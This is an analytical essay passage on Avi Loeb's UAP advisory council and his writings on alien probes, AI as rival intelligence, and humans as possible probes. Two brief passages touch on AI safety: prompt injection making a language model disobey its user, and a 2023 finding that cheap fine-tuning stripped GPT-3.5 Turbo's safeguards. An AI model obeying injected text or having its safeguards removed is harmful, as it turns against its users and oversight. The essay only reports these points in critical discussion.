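Loeb was also assembling a group of scientists to advise the US government on UAP. He told Keating that a messenger came to his home, and that he began recruiting after about a week of further conversations. *A UAP Science Advisory Council to the U.S. Government* (Loeb, 2026) lists the bodies that asked him to form the group, including the White House, the FBI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, which investigates UAP reports.

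When Keating asked whether the White House would announce the council, Loeb said only that it stood behind President Trump's directive to declassify UAP records. Independent reporting soon supported his account. On 30 June, Binkley (2026) reported in *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories is picked* that the White House had chosen Loeb to lead the group, which would report to a new White House panel on UAP. Kovac (2026) identified the group in *The White House goes all in on aliens* as the UAP Science Advisory Council and said that its members hoped to publish in peer-reviewed journals. Loeb expected its budget to cover only travel, with no pay for members.

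The council has about 18 members, whose expertise ranges from physics, oceanography and statistics to psychology. Loeb told Keating that he had chosen one sceptic to guard against bias. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, is a member and has a $1,000 bet with Loeb that nobody will find aliens by the end of 2030. One sceptic among about 18 members whom Loeb, the chairman, picked himself is a modest safeguard. Peer review would be a stronger one, and *White House appoints Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb* (David, 2026) quotes a promise to apply the same rigour that members use in their own fields. But Loeb also said he would sign a non-disclosure agreement if necessary, which could prevent outside reviewers from checking the evidence.

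Some members will use machine learning to search government data for outliers, or records that don't resemble anything familiar. This is a sensible way to sort far more material than people could examine, but most outliers will be mundane. Loeb told Into the Impossible that even one non-human object in a million would be the biggest discovery in science. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary object in a thousand, people would have to investigate a thousand false leads along with that one object.

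Loeb gave an example of that work. Some photographs by Apollo astronauts show blue dots that people had taken for UFOs. Loeb noticed that the dots also appeared on parts of the film that the lens had never exposed, so they could not be objects in the sky, and he attributed them to cosmic rays. Software given only the exposed part of each picture could have flagged the dots as unusual without finding their cause.

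Loeb told Modern CTO that by late July the council had asked the government for 50 items of information and recommended new sensors. The government had by then released four batches of UAP files, and he said none contained conclusive evidence of objects not made by people. Still, he argued that the objects might not be of human origin, because officials would not have come to scientists like him if they were confident the objects were human technology. This inference is weak, since a blurred recording of a foreign drone would also leave officials uncertain. In June he had told Keating that he started by assuming espionage and that better data would most likely reveal human technology.

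## How the interviews differ from his essays

Loeb's short opinion essays make largely the same claims about AI as his interviews. They tend to be more careful about how intelligent AI will become, and they discuss dangers that podcast hosts seldom ask about. He writes them quickly, and they are not scholarly work. *Opinion Essays*, a dated list on a Harvard website, includes 33 titles for April 2026 alone. Many of the essays appear on Medium, where anyone can publish without an editor.

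Loeb often writes an essay first and then repeats it in interviews. He published "Our Next Decade with AI" on 10 December 2024 and "New-Jersey Drones and Dark Comets" four days later, and discussed both subjects on the Afraid of Nothing Podcast before the end of the month. He wrote about the objects over Ukraine in October 2022, almost four years before he described them on Modern CTO.

### Alien probes

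*How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe* came out in Scientific American on 12 July 2021, three days after the two Future of Life Institute interviews. Loeb argues that evolution did not equip living creatures for journeys between stars, so the first aliens people meet will probably be machines. These would hibernate on the way, recharge in starlight, and use 3D printers to copy themselves on the planets they reached. The machines that lasted longest and multiplied fastest would spread through the galaxy, and by now could have reached every star. Loeb says people should first find out what data such a machine is collecting, then see how it reacts to them, and only then try to get its attention.

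Much of this matches the interviews, including the Trojan horse, the role for the United Nations and the parents who need their children's help with the internet. The essay has no more calculations or references than the interviews do, but its forecast about AI is more careful. Loeb told the podcast that within a decade AI systems "will be more intelligent than people". In the essay they are "likely to supersede many features of human intelligence" over the same period. The written forecast has already come true, but the truth of the spoken one depends on what he meant by "more intelligent". He probably left out the qualifications when speaking, since he is unlikely to have changed his mind in three days.

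In the essay, Loeb also included computing experts, who would interpret any signals. His spoken advice had involved only physicists and policymakers.

The essay is much more pessimistic than the shorter interview about whether the machines would be peaceful. In the interview, Loeb had hoped that intelligent aliens would prefer trade to killing. In the essay, he recalls a podcast host asking him whether aliens would follow the morality of Immanuel Kant, who thought that moral duties bind every rational being. Loeb doubted it. He expected people to meet whichever machines had spread most successfully, whatever their morals, and he ended by comparing the encounter to a gunfight whose survivor might be the "first to draw a weapon without hesitation".

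That ending doesn't follow from his argument. Selection for spreading gives a reason to expect many machines, but not to expect hostile ones. Dandelions, for example, have spread over most of the world without attacking anyone. Shooting first would also be a poor tactic against machines that copy themselves, since destroying one would leave the rest. The ending also contradicts his advice a few paragraphs earlier to watch before acting and avoid sending mixed messages.

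On the podcast, Loeb suggested that 'Oumuamua was a receiver. In the essay, he adds that the same thin, flat dish might have collected sunlight to recharge its batteries. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a disc a hundred metres across intercepts more than ten megawatts of sunlight, which would have been plenty. But 'Oumuamua was tumbling, which would have made it hard to keep a dish pointed at anything.

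Loeb has consistently proposed using human AI to interpret alien AI. The proposal appears in the essay, the 2021 interview and Science Times' *Harvard Professor Says We Might Encounter Superhuman Intelligence on Earth* (2024), which says people may need an artificial superintelligence to understand an extraterrestrial one. He repeated it in a 2023 documentary by Mark Christopher Lee. DailyAI's *Aliens could communicate with human AI, claims expert* (2023) quotes him as saying in the film that AI has the "patience" for a journey of 50,000 years to the nearest star. Viva quotes him as saying that alien systems might "feel a kinship" with human ones, an idea he had raised a year earlier in an essay called "Could UAP Have Kinship to Our AI Systems".

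If a human-made AI felt kinship with an alien one, it would be an unreliable interpreter, which is a problem for Loeb's remedy. Two machines would have no reason to share goals just because they run on similar chips. But an alien machine might manipulate a human-made one even without kinship. Text hidden in a web page can already make a language model disobey its user, an attack known as prompt injection, and a signal from a much more intelligent sender might do the same to the software decoding it.

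In the Harvard Gazette (2022), Loeb also said that aliens might have no more wish to communicate with people than people have to talk to ants. An interpreter would then have very little to translate.

### AI as a rival intelligence

In *Will ET or AI Represent Our First Encounter with Superhuman Intelligence?*, a May 2024 essay for The Debrief, Loeb argues that either aliens or AI could end humanity's belief that it is the most intelligent thing in existence. He says people have always overrated their importance, although they arrived very late in the history of the universe. He quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had argued in the New York Times that programs like ChatGPT match patterns in enormous amounts of data, whereas the human mind finds explanations from very little. Loeb replies that a machine can make trivial mistakes at one task while being superhuman at another, and that many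 of his summer interns hallucinate too. He thinks people will probably encounter a superhuman intelligence, alien or artificial, within ten years.

In an essay, Loeb has room to set out an opponent's case, such as Chomsky's, at length before answering it. AI's later successes in mathematics support Loeb's view of what such systems can achieve over Chomsky's. Chomsky still has a point about data, because a language model trains on trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that.

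Loeb's numbers are no more exact in his essays than in his interviews. He says that if the history of the universe were a single day, humans would have arrived in the last ten seconds. Ten seconds on that scale is 1.6 million years, but *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so it would have arrived in the last two seconds.

The essay and his spoken remarks differ most on what happens when AI systems become larger than the brain. In the essay, he writes that a language model with more connections than the brain has synapses should be "as unpredictable and fascinating as the human mind". He went further when speaking about AI systems with more parameters (the adjustable numbers that set the strength of a network's connections) than the brain. Curiosmos quotes him as saying that they "will show the qualities we call free will" and consciousness. IFLScience's *AI Aliens* traces the remarks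 to an interview with Popular Mechanics.

These predictions differ because anyone can check whether a machine is hard to predict, but there is no agreed test for whether it is conscious. Unpredictability also doesn't imply consciousness. Nobody thinks a pendulum with a joint in the middle is conscious, even though its motion is unpredictable.

Size is also a doubtful threshold for either prediction. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses. In 2022 a Chinese team reported that its BaGuaLu system could train networks with 174 trillion parameters, but a network of that size would have no abilities before training, even with all its connections in place. Loeb nonetheless uses the same measure for aliens in *AI or aliens*, where he asks how many of the intelligences that have emerged since the Big Bang have more parameters than the human brain.

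Loeb's essays do not always agree with one another. In *The scientific case for the existence of intelligent alien life* (2025), he complained that comet experts had "behaved like artificial intelligence systems" when they identified 3I/ATLAS, because they could only reflect the data they had trained on. He made nearly the same comparison when he spoke to Jekielek. This comparison is hard to reconcile with his May 2024 essay, in which he described AI as about to surpass its makers. It is also a little unfair to the experts, since Loeb himself came to think 3I/ATLAS was most likely a comet, though a stranger one than they had expected.

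### The dangers of AI

Loeb has written about AI risk more often than his interviews suggest. He lists essays from March 2023 and January 2024 on who should be legally liable for what AI does. Another, from April 2023, compares AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) to helicopter parenting. In early 2025 he published "The National Security Risk from a Dynamic ChatGPT" and "The Existential Risk from Polyamory of Artificial General Intelligence". "How to Mitigate Global Concerns of Doomers" followed in February 2026. The titles alone don't show what he concluded.

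These dates help explain what Loeb left out of the interviews. In his conversation with Jekielek, published in March 2026, the AI danger he described was fake video. He had published his essay on doomers, which dealt with larger risks, only a month earlier, so the conversation probably turned to other subjects. That doesn't explain his silence in 2021, because Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute had brought up AI risk himself. Loeb may have given the subject little thought before 2023, when he began writing essays on liability and alignment after ChatGPT had made AI risk a popular subject.

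His list of the world's troubles has grown in the same way. In 2021 he named climate change and nuclear weapons. According to IBTimes UK's *Are Aliens Even Real?*, his written answers to questions on Medium listed wars, the climate crisis, political polarisation and runaway technology.

Loeb recommended official channels to Jekielek as a remedy for fake videos. The title of one of his December 2025 essays reports another remedy, YouTube's removal of an AI-generated channel about 3I/ATLAS. Removal protects even viewers who would never think to check, but only after the videos have had time to spread.

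Loeb has used one of his favourite phrases, "lipstick on a pig", in two ways. He told Jekielek that thinking of AI as similar to people was like putting lipstick on a pig. In Curiosmos, the lipstick is the training that aligns AI with human values. The second meaning is much more worrying because it implies that safety training changes only the surface of a system, and there is some evidence that this is true. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on just ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, their result concerns how companies trained the model and doesn't support the idea that AI is alien because it runs on silicon.

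Loeb says little, in speech or in writing, about how to remedy the larger danger. He ends the Debrief essay by saying that people must make sure they are not on the "menu" of aliens or AI, but he doesn't say how. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI Is Actually a Form of ‘Alien Intelligence,’ Harvard Professor Claims* quotes him as saying that it will be essential for humans "to maintain superiority". But he expects AI to surpass the human brain soon, and he doesn't explain how people could stay superior to something more intelligent.

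### Humans as alien probes

In June 2026 Loeb suggested in both an essay and a podcast interview that people might themselves be alien technology. IBTimes UK reported the idea on 18 June and credited the essay, a new Medium post about whether alien visitors would have intelligence based on silicon chips or synthetic biology, rather than his interview with Keating, which Into the Impossible had released the day before. The essay and the interview probably drew on the same earlier exchange. Loeb told Keating that someone had asked him a few days before why nobody had seen self-replicating probes, and that he had replied that people see them every day, because living things copy themselves.

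In the essay, as quoted by IBTimes UK, Loeb suggests that humans may be "intelligent, self-replicating and self-repairing autonomous probes" built by an advanced civilisation. On Into the Impossible, he said "maybe we are self replicating probes that came from another place", without mentioning a builder, intelligence or repair. Both versions are tentative, although the IBTimes UK headline used the stronger word "Claims".

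Loeb had raised the idea before. In the title of a January 2025 essay, he asked whether life on Earth descends from self-replicating machines of extraterrestrial origin. In another essay for The Debrief, he had written that an alien probe might hold artificial intelligence, natural intelligence or "a strange mix of the two". Still, his emphasis has changed since 2021, when he wrote in Scientific American that any traces of aliens would probably be "technology, not biology". His objection then was to creatures that had evolved to live on a planet. It does not apply to organisms engineered for space travel, so he has extended his earlier view more than reversed it.

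In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a single civilisation could fill the galaxy with self-copying probes. If every probe builds one more, 37 rounds of copying turn one probe into about 137 billion, enough for a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Even at 'Oumuamua's speed, a probe could cross the galaxy in a little over a billion years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old. Tipler concluded from the absence of such probes that humans are probably alone. Loeb answers that the probes are here and people have failed to recognise them.

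His answer shows a gap in Tipler's argument, since a probe need not look like a machine, but it provides no evidence that such probes exist. Life that began naturally on Earth would also copy itself, so self-replication is no reason to prefer an alien origin.

The idea's meaning also depends on what the aliens are supposed to have sent. The shared ancestry of life on Earth rules out their having sent fully formed humans, but they could have sent the first microbes, as Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the chemist Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973. In that case the probe was a microbe, and "intelligent" is the wrong word for it. Intelligence able to build a radio took well over three billion years to appear and was never guaranteed to.

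Loeb mentioned a third possibility to Keating, that an "interstellar gardener" had stepped in at milestones along the way to human intelligence. This version is easier to check because engineered genes could stand out as long stretches of DNA with no counterpart in related animals. But geneticists can match nearly all of the human genome to that of other apes. If the gardener made only small edits to existing genes, nobody could tell them from ordinary mutations.
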